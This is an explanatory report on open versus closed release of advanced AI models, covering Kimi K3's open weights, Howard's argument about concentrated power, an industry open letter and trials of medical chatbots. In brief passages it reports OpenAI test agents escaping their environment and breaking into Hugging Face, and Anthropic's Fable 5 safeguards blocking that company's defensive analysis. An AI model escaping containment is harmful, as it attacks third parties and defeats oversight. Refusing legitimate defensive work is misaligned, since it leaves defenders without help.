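# Public access to advanced AI: individual empowerment, concentrated power and the charge of regulatory capture

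## What is the dispute about?

The dispute over public access to advanced AI is about who should be able to use the most capable AI models, on what terms, and who should set those terms. Some developers, investors and researchers want the models to be available to as many people as possible, because they expect ordinary people to gain abilities that only experts and large organisations have had until now. Others expect small groups to do great damage with the same models, or doubt that wide use weakens the control of the companies that build them. Much depends on how each developer decides to release a model after training it.

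One example is Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot opened it to customers on 17 July 2026 through its own chat site and apps, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. API customers paid $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of new input and $15 per million of output, according to Mynavi News' *Fable 5 / GPT 5.6 Solに肉薄、2.8兆パラメータに到達した「Kimi K3」公開* (2026). On 27 July Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an answer. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, and developers may download, alter and host the model freely, according to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). Moonshot could have stopped at the chat service, or opened the model only to users it had approved, and each of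 these choices leaves control with different people.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Anyone the developer accepts as a customer | The developer; users see only the answers | The developer | The developer, at any time |
| API | Programmers, and the customers of whatever they build | The developer; outsiders can run systematic tests | The developer, and customers where it offers further training | The developer, for one customer or for all |
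| Restricted access | People and organisations on an approved list | Approved users, as far as the developer allows | Approved users, as far as the developer allows | The developer, while the model stays on its servers |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware, or with access to a company that hosts the model | Anyone with the skill | Anyone with the skill and some computing power | Nobody |

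The table shortens a longer scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one published with all its parts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven. In practice, the rows differ in whose computers hold the weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can record requests, limit how many a customer sends and close an account. It can also let customers change the model without handing it over. For example, OpenAI has offered fine-tuning of GPT-5 (further training on a customer's own examples) through an API.

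Restricting a model to an approved list of users works only if its weights do not leak. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to academic researchers and others case by case. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) report in *Democratising AI* that the weights leaked a week later and became available to anyone on a file-sharing network.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, after it is published. Hugging Face, the website where Moonshot put K3, can delete a file, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. Users can also train the safeguards out of such a model, and the developer cannot make them install a corrected version. A developer worried about any of this can delay releasing a model in any form. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example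 of a model it was holding back until the model could meet the company's safety standards.

Publishing a model's weights still does not enable everyone to run it. The K3 files come to 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Downloading them would take about a day and a half on a 100-megabit connection, and an ordinary household computer could not then run the model at a useful speed. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes release from access, which also requires computing resources, a usable interface and a model that is good for the task. Most people who use K3 will therefore do so through a company's servers, though the company need not be Moonshot. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours wide diffusion of AI, points out in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that any firm with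 servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and that competition among these firms pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

### What "open" and "democratic" mean

People often call K3 and models like it "open source", a software term meaning that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. An AI model has more parts than a program: the weights, the code that runs them, the code and data that produced them, and the documents that explain the process. A developer can publish any of these without the others, under a licence that may or may not restrict their use. Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Meta attached restrictive conditions to its later Llama models and kept the training code. The research collective BigScience published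 weights, data and code for its model BLOOM, but limited the permitted uses. *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI*, a 2026 article by lawyers in The Legal 500, found no single accepted definition.

Which parts of a model are released affects both the harms and the benefits. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the London think tank Demos, told the Carnegie Council that most of the harms people fear from open release require only the weights, while many of the benefits require much more. She compared weights to an MP3 file, which needs a player and doesn't show how the recording was made. Her point about benefits holds for researchers who want to reproduce or audit a model, but less well for people who only want to run one. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They found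 "purists", who demand the training data or a proper open-source licence, and "pragmatists", who accept any release they can use. Members valued privacy, local control and a model that stays the same unless they change it, all of which published weights and free software can largely provide. Because the forum attracts enthusiasts, the study is much better evidence of what open weights offer skilled users than of what they offer everyone else.

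"Democratising AI" is an even looser phrase. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues found four aims behind it. The first is for more people to use AI, and the second is for more people to help build it, as over 1,000 volunteers did with BLOOM. The third is to spread the profits beyond the companies. One such proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind a firm to give away a meaningful part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. The fourth is shared governance, which gives the people affected by AI a say in decisions about it through legislation, public hearings or citizens' assemblies.

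These aims can conflict. An AI tool for drug discovery is very useful to a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to discover new toxins. If the public, knowing this, chose to restrict the tool, shared governance would mean less use and less development. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wide use, wide development and shared profits are good only to the extent that the people affected want them. This is a strong reply to a company that calls its own decision to publish a model democratic. It is less helpful in deciding what to do about K3, because no single public governs a model that a Chinese company offers for download almost everywhere, and Seger and colleagues concede that existing democratic institutions cover only decisions made inside democratic societies.

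### Two senses of power

Both camps say they want to spread power, but they often mean different things by it. Political theorists distinguish "power to" from "power over". A person has "power to" when she can do things such as draft a contract, write a program or read a scan. She has "power over" other people when she can make them comply, usually because she controls something they need or fear. One kind of power can increase without the other.

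Suppose two hundred small accountancy offices subscribe to the same AI service. Each now does three days' work in one, and clients pay less. After some years, the offices have let their junior staff go and can no longer meet a filing deadline without the service. Its owner can now triple the price, forbid certain kinds of client or close the account of an office that complains, and the other offices will notice. All two hundred offices have gained "power to" do more work, but one company that none of them had to deal with before has gained "power over" them. If the owner had published the model's weights, the offices could move to another host, which would weaken the owner's hold, though they would still depend on somebody's servers.

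A real case of such dependence occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, said in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that Hugging Face had defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of the time. His account is second-hand, since he does not work at Hugging Face, and he was arguing for open models. If he is right, a closed provider's rules determined which tools the victim of an attack could use.

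### Three claims that can all be true

Much of the quarrel comes down to three claims, which speakers tend to run together:

- Wide access empowers individuals, because it gives them abilities they would otherwise have to buy from professionals or do without.
- Wide access enables large-scale harm, because it gives the same abilities to people who want to hurt others.
- Safety concerns serve incumbents, the companies already established in the market, because rules written in the name of safety keep competitors out.

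Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) presents three positions in the dispute. Researchers and start-ups defend broad access as essential to competition and science. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects that a developer who has published a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry or its leading firms instead of the public.

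The three claims rest on different facts, so settling one does not settle the others. Whether access empowers people depends on what they manage to do with a model that they could not do before. The danger depends on what the most malicious users could do with it and how well everyone else can defend themselves. The charge of regulatory capture depends on who gains from safety rules and who lobbied for them. The claims can all be true at once, as they are for prescription rules on strong painkillers. Selling these drugs without a prescription would spare many patients the cost of a doctor's visit, but it would also lead to more overdoses, and doctors earn money from the rule.

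The charge against incumbents can mean that safety rules would profit the leading companies, that the companies give their warnings for the sake of that profit, or that the warnings are false. Only false warnings would contradict the claim about harm, and neither profit nor motive proves them false. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei has acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would shield American companies such as his own from competition, but has denied that this was ever his goal. He is an interested party, so nobody has to take his word for it, but even proof that he was lying would not show what an attacker could do with a powerful open model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya examined Anthropic's position and judged its cybersecurity concerns credible, but also said that restricting access may favour large AI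 companies.

Some companies that support open weights also have a commercial interest in them. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said he wants to win users through openness. Microsoft and Amazon publicly defend open weights, and they rent servers to other companies that run open-weight models.

The disagreement is also narrower than the slogans suggest. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and Seger told the Carnegie Council that the argument often concerns only the most capable systems. The remaining dispute is over how large the benefits and harms are for models near the frontier, and who should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish.

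### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI set an early precedent in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. Over the next three years, Solaiman found, large companies tended to keep their more powerful language models closed, while groups founded on openness, such as BigScience, published theirs. The LLaMA leak of early 2023 then made the weights of a large company's model widely available. In May of that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models, and critics answered that licences would protect companies like his. Meanwhile, open-weight models were catching up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, and in August OpenAI published its first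 open-weight models since GPT-2. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The release of Kimi K3 in July restarted the dispute.

The announcement of K3 caused AI-related shares to fall. The model scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder reported that an independent British test had found its cyber capabilities far behind theirs. Axios reported that K3 cost a fraction of what American models cost, while The Decoder reported that it cost slightly less. Officials in Washington considered action against Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter opposing restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed it within days, although both depend on closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according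 to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

By the autumn the administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models but had still not restricted the models themselves, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In early December DeepSeek, which had done much to spread open release, published a risk-management framework that limits its own use of the practice. The framework sets conditions for future releases and provides for restrictions on opening the weights of the company's most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

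## Why would wide access give individuals more power?

In July 2023 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published a policy paper proposing rules for the most capable AI models. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches AI programming for free, set out to review it. His review became the most ambitious argument for open distribution, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that such rules could do more damage than the models, and he worried mainly about who would hold the models' weights. Other advocates focus more on what an ordinary person gains from a cheap expert adviser, and that argument can succeed even if Howard's fails.

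### Howard's argument about the power gap

Howard starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose tool safe in advance. A computer that can send email can send a blackmail threat, and a model that can answer nearly any question can answer a criminal's. A regulator who demands a guarantee therefore has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use it only through a controlled service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Howard then argues that:

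- people who hold a full model have far more power than people who can use it only through a restricted service;
- licensing the development of such models would leave few holders;
- a society cannot sustain a difference in power that large.

The holder of a full model can retrain it for any task, inspect its internal calculations and change its weights directly. She can also use it to build a better one, so Howard expects the leaders to pull further ahead. To test how much the weights matter, one could give two groups the same model and the same job, but give one group the weights and the other only the chat service. Having the weights would probably make no difference to someone writing a letter to a landlord, but it would make a large difference to scientists studying why the model makes mistakes or a hacker trying to stop it from refusing requests. The test would miss much of a developer's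 advantage, because publishing an existing model's weights does not give outsiders the developer's newer, unreleased models or enough computers to run thousands of copies at once.

Howard argues that licensing would force a newcomer to ask permission before building anything as good as the best existing model. A group that publishes its model's weights would struggle to get permission, since it cannot promise what strangers will do with them. The licensing board would also become a target for regulatory capture. Economists could check the effect on newcomers by comparing how many firms entered industries such as banking or drug manufacture before and after governments required licences.

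However, the frontier had few developers even without a licence. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million, and The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* puts the figure for advanced models in the billions. Some firms have also become less open by choice. Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep later ones behind paywalls, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. A licence would therefore be one of several causes of concentration, though it could still stop another developer like Moonshot from publishing.

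The last premise is the hardest to test. Howard expects everyone who is shut out to try to get access. Governments and big companies would train their own models, criminals would steal weights through bribery or blackmail, and ambitious people would take over the organisations that have them. He says that large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subservience of whole societies, but he doesn't examine any case in detail. To confirm this, a historian would have to collect cases in which a few groups held a decisive technology, including those that ended peacefully. Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for his argument, because a handful of states have held them, uneasily, for about eighty years without the collapse he predicts.

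Howard's premises are also in tension. He argues that control is futile because anyone can copy weights and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model. But the easier copying and training are, the less a licence would confine power to a few companies. His answer is that thieves and the very rich would get the models while law-abiding people went without. That would be bad, but it differs from rule by a few licensed firms.

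### Regulating use instead

Howard would instead regulate what people do with models and leave the training of models alone. As with most other tools, a person who harms someone with an AI system would be liable, and the toolmaker generally would not. High-risk applications, such as those in medicine, would have their own rules. Developers would disclose how they built a model, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to say so, and some connections would need an audit first. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, governments would secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job but thinks it would be far smaller than policing every computer. He also wants support for open-source models, so that academics and security experts everywhere can look for threats and share their defences.

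Much of this could coexist with rules on development. Howard rejects such rules because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, and he concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". That claim is harder to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible. Howard could reply that testing an agent with access to tools is a kind of use. But then his rules on use would have to apply inside the developer's laboratory before release, which is close to what he opposes.

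### What the licensing paper proposed

The paper that Howard attacked is milder than his essay suggests. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing, and several possible means of enforcement, including licensing. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller developers with the costs. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where several of them worked, called the open release of models behind the frontier "an important public good" in its summary of the paper.

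Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author who worked at OpenAI when the paper appeared, later replied that it had acknowledged each of Howard's major points. The text largely supports his claim. It lists the centralisation of power, the abuse of government powers and regulatory capture among the possible effects of its own proposals, and it thanks Howard for his comments. O'Keefe conceded that the paper should have said more about centralisation, but he still thought there was a good case for some licensing.

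Anderljung and colleagues proposed countering centralisation with government powers to stop abuses of market dominance, along with public support for wide access to low-risk, beneficial systems. Howard would say that this is the restricted service he was complaining about. The proposal is reasonable if a good service gives people most of what the weights would, but Howard's first premise is that it doesn't. If he is right, the proposal would leave the gap unchanged.

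They also disagree about what a powerful model is like. O'Keefe writes that at a webinar in July 2023 the authors asked Howard whether he would still want to publish an AI system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. Howard answered that AI is not like an atom bomb. This is a weak answer, because his essay concerns the possibility that AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls first, he writes, the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and perhaps let companies capture a fairly valuable market. His argument is therefore most urgent if AI does become that powerful, which is also when a mistaken release would do the most harm, so it depends on the further claim that a well-equipped public can protect itself from a well-equipped minority.

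### An expert for everyone

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient and knowledgeable AI tutor, and that every person would have an AI assistant, coach, adviser and therapist. Rich people already pay people for this kind of help, so if Andreessen is right, those with the least access to professionals should gain the most.

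Wide access gives individuals more power only if a model gives good advice when ordinary people ask for it, which is a harder test than an exam question written by a specialist, and if they can act on that advice. A tenant may learn from a chatbot that her landlord owes her the deposit, but she still has to file the claim and take a morning off work for the hearing. Experiments can test whether access helps by giving some people a model and others only their usual resources. If the group with the model makes no better decisions, the model has given them little power. The sections on medicine and on law and finance report on such experiments.

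Andreessen also wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. That position doesn't follow from his promise of a tutor for every child, because a company could provide the tutors through cheap subscriptions to a closed model. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in both claims.

In *Power to the People* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that language models were benefiting ordinary people more than companies and governments. He contrasted them with technologies such as computers and the internet, which started with governments and large organisations and spread to individuals later. He attributed the difference to the models' passable knowledge of a great many subjects, which is very useful to somebody who knows one trade well and little about the rest. The same model is only a modest improvement for a large company,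 which already employs lawyers and programmers, cannot tolerate many mistakes and has to fit anything new into its old systems.

Surveys of who uses the models, and for what, can check whether individuals adopted them early, but early use doesn't necessarily bring power. A student who has a homework helper before the defence ministry has a working system hasn't gained power relative to the ministry. Karpathy also made his argument conditional on money not buying a much better chatbot. In early 2025 it could not, and Bill Gates used the same GPT-4o as everyone else. Once money could buy a far better one, Karpathy expected large organisations to use their resources to regain their advantage, and the rich to move ahead of other individuals.

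One can watch for such a gap by comparing what the best model achieves on an ordinary subscription and on an unlimited budget. The gap can also open without any change in price if a developer keeps using its best model internally before releasing it, because no subscription would then give the public equal access.

### The companies' letter

By 2026 open weights had much wealthier defenders than Howard. Their fullest joint statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July, after the announcement of Kimi K3. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with coordinating the letter and reads it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models. Two days before the letter, more than 200 start-ups had sent the government their own. The Indian Express reported that they warned that restricting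 foreign models could weaken American start-ups and give the largest AI companies a monopoly.

The July letter makes four main claims. The first is that organisations can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. The organisations it lists as gaining from this are start-ups, established businesses, universities and public institutions. Individuals appear mostly as the eventual beneficiaries of a stronger economy, so the letter supports Andreessen's promise only indirectly. It also contains no figures on use. Good evidence would be a count of small organisations that now do something with an open model that they could not afford to do with a closed one.

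They also claim that open weights increase competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. If competition among hosts lowers the price of an open model, as the Manhattan Institute expects, closed developers should have to cut their prices too. But if customers keep paying more for a slightly better closed model, open weights will hold down prices only at the cheaper end of the market.

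The third claim, about control, is closest to Howard's. A customer who has the model's weights can keep her data private, adapt the model and avoid depending on one provider. One could test this claim by looking at what customers do when a provider raises its price or changes its terms. Many may find it hard to switch, even though they are free to, because their staff, software and habits are adapted to that provider.

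The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent testers will find flaws a closed developer misses. The episode at Hugging Face supports the first point. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that his colleagues first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but its safeguards could not identify their work as defensive. They then contained the attack "very quickly" with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Because Jernite works at the company, his account is better evidence than Rathle's second-hand version. It is still one case, and Anthropic could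 have prevented the problem by approving Hugging Face for fewer restrictions in advance. Judging the whole claim would require comparing the attacks that open models help to stop with the attacks they make possible.

### Who signed, and what they gain

The letter first appeared with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed, and *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) described them as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the same day that he was glad to see the letter. By the next day, OpenAI was among the 32 signatories listed in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), and IT-Online's list of 27 July included Google. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic's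 reasons for not signing are covered in the discussion of large-scale harm.

OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of its own plans, because the letter does not commit anybody to publish weights and a company can sign it while keeping its best models closed. OpenAI had earlier warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune. The signatories ask the government to pay for resources such as shared training data and computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask officials not to treat distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as theft in itself.

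Most signatories would profit if the government agreed. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that open models could increase the use of AI worldwide, and with it chip sales for firms like Nvidia, which can sell to every host whichever model is popular. Cloud companies, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft and Amazon, can earn money by hosting models that others paid to train. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own shares in start-ups that would otherwise pay a closed developer for each request. The signatories also include non-profits such as the Linux Foundation, but no trade unions, patients' groups or consumer associations.

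These interests match the public's on price, since a company that sells computing wants people to use a lot of AI and is happy for the model to be free. They are a worse guide to the risks, because if a stranger misuses a downloaded model, the victims bear most of the loss and the firm that sold the chips has already been paid. The letter's arguments may still be right, but the number of signatures is very little extra evidence for them.

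### What requires the weights

Cheap hosted access already gives people much of what Andreessen promised. Twenty 500-word answers a day use roughly 400,000 tokens a month, which cost about $6 at Moonshot's price for K3's output. Questions cost extra, and a model that reasons at length before answering can use several times as many tokens, but the total is still less than an hour's wages for many people in rich countries. Published weights add other benefits.

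| What the user wants | Closed hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Broad expert advice at a low price | Available now | Available, usually through a hosting company |
| Privacy | Depends on the provider's promises | Strong if she runs the model herself; otherwise depends on the host |
| Changes to the model | Only those the provider offers | Any she has the skill and computing power to make, including removal of the safeguards |
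| Protection from withdrawal | Only what the contract gives her | Her copy keeps working, or she can move to another host |
| Help with work that the safeguards block | Only if the provider makes an exception | Available, if necessary after retraining |

These extra benefits matter a great deal to some users. A defence lawyer may not want a technology company to hold her client's account of a crime, and a hospital that has built its records system around one model can't easily cope if the provider retires it. Individuals will find it harder to get the full benefit, because they can't run K3 at home. Someone who wants complete privacy there has to use a smaller and usually weaker model. If she uses K3 through a host instead, the host can read what she types unless it has taken special measures to prevent that.

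Open weights may also help people who never download them, if competition among companies hosting open models forces closed developers to charge less. One could measure this effect by comparing closed developers' prices for similar work before and after a strong open release, allowing for the general fall in computing costs. If prices fell much more than that general trend explains, it would mean that restrictions on open models cost ordinary subscribers money.

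## Does AI give the public useful medical expertise?

Medicine is where researchers have most thoroughly tested the promise that AI can give everyone an expert. Their studies measure three different things, which news reports often confuse. Some give a model a written case and mark its answer. Others give doctors or nurses a model and check whether they make fewer mistakes. A few give members of the public a model and check whether they make better decisions about their health. This last kind tests the promise most directly, but most of the impressive scores come from the first kind, in which the model works alone.

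### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models alone and people using them on the same medical cases. The team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 British adults online between August and October 2024 and matched each group to the national population. Each participant worked through up to two cases, which described an illness as if it were the participant's own. The ten cases included a common cold, gallstones and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

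The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most of them searched the web or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Everyone then said which service they needed and which conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

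| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right service | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

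The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in choosing a service. Across the whole trial, about 43% of the choices of service were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Choosing the right service matters more than identifying the condition, because a hospital will treat patients who don't know what is wrong with them. The chatbots neither helped nor hurt that choice. They were also being compared with a good free website from a national health service. A chatbot might compare better in a country that has nothing similar, and the team plans to repeat the study in other countries and languages, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report.

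### Where the help was lost

Models given the full case nearly always identified a relevant condition, but when participants described the case in conversation, the models mentioned one only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

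The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to a passing mention of Saudi Arabia, and another gave a British user the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of the brain haemorrhage in very similar words. Newsmax reports that the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, while the one who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room.

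Participants lost more of the chatbots' help when they had to pick out the right answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than someone choosing from the chatbot's suggestions at random. A general practitioner who co-authored the trial explains in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the right diagnosis was often somewhere in the conversation, but people did not always notice or remember it.

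Even when given the whole case, the models themselves chose the right service only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who followed their advice perfectly would still often have gone to the wrong place.

A developer would not have learned any of this from the usual tests. The researchers gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where the people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores were unrelated to which cases real people found hard.

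Publishing the weights would not have fixed these problems. People who used Llama 3, an open-weight model, had much the same difficulties as those who used GPT-4o. For this kind of advice, how well the chatbot questions its user probably matters more than who holds the model.

### Newer models

The three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's current models were significantly better at answering health questions, citing internal data, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. OpenAI sells a health product, so this claim needs outside evidence. In the same article, Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, raises a fairer objection to the trial, which is that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own symptoms than about invented ones.

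Newer models still misjudge urgency when researchers test them alone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented in 16 variations. The system recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. It advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which proposes a new test for such systems, notes that the tool also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have handled at home.

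The design of a test accounts for some of these errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared answers in a constrained format with answers in ordinary language. One of its prompts required a single-letter answer and told the model not to wait for clarifying questions. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were right 63.6% of the time in the constrained format and 70.1% of the time in ordinary language. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was.

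Google has run the largest recent trials with real users. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who asked about their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, for instance by asking the questions that medical students learn to ask. These four versions were about 28% more accurate on average. Doctors who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they could not ask their own questions or examine the patient.

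These results suggest that a better interview can recover much of the information that participants in Oxford left out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the tidy case that a benchmark supplies. Users don't seem to mind the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people rated a chatbot that asked for context first as more helpful than the underlying model.

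However, the Google trial measured only the chatbot's diagnosis. It counted a success when the true condition appeared anywhere among five suggestions, but the Oxford participants had trouble choosing from about two. The trial did not measure whether users went to the right service, and it had no comparison group without AI. The true conditions were those that users said their doctors had given them, and only 1,228 participants supplied this information.

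*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Google trial, which tested how well a chatbot prepares people for an appointment. It compared a chatbot that followed a set series of steps with a plain one built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Again, there was no group without a chatbot. After using the structured version, 73.8% of respondents felt prepared, against 57.0% with the plain one. Clinicians who did not know the study's design also judged the structured version's conversations more complete. But the clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' own, so feeling prepared is poor evidence of having been well prepared.

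The gap between the medical knowledge in models and the benefit users get from it may therefore have narrowed, but these trials cannot show that it has closed. Showing that would require repeating the Oxford trial with a control group without AI and a current model that interviews its users.

### When a clinician uses the model

Clinicians can supply details patients leave out and are better at spotting bad answers, so AI might help patients more through their clinics. The need is greatest in poor countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship provide much of the basic care.

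*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks the patient's electronic record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds nothing wrong, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a danger that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and the study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with and without the tool.

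Independent physicians checked a selection of the records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging its clinicians to use the tool. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

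OpenAI employees wrote the paper with Penda employees, and the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study's main figures rest on the physicians' judgement, which gives some protection against bias. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, also rated visits, and its ratings showed a 22% fall in treatment errors. Another weakness is that the physicians judged written records, because a tool that reminds clinicians to write things down may improve the record more than the care.

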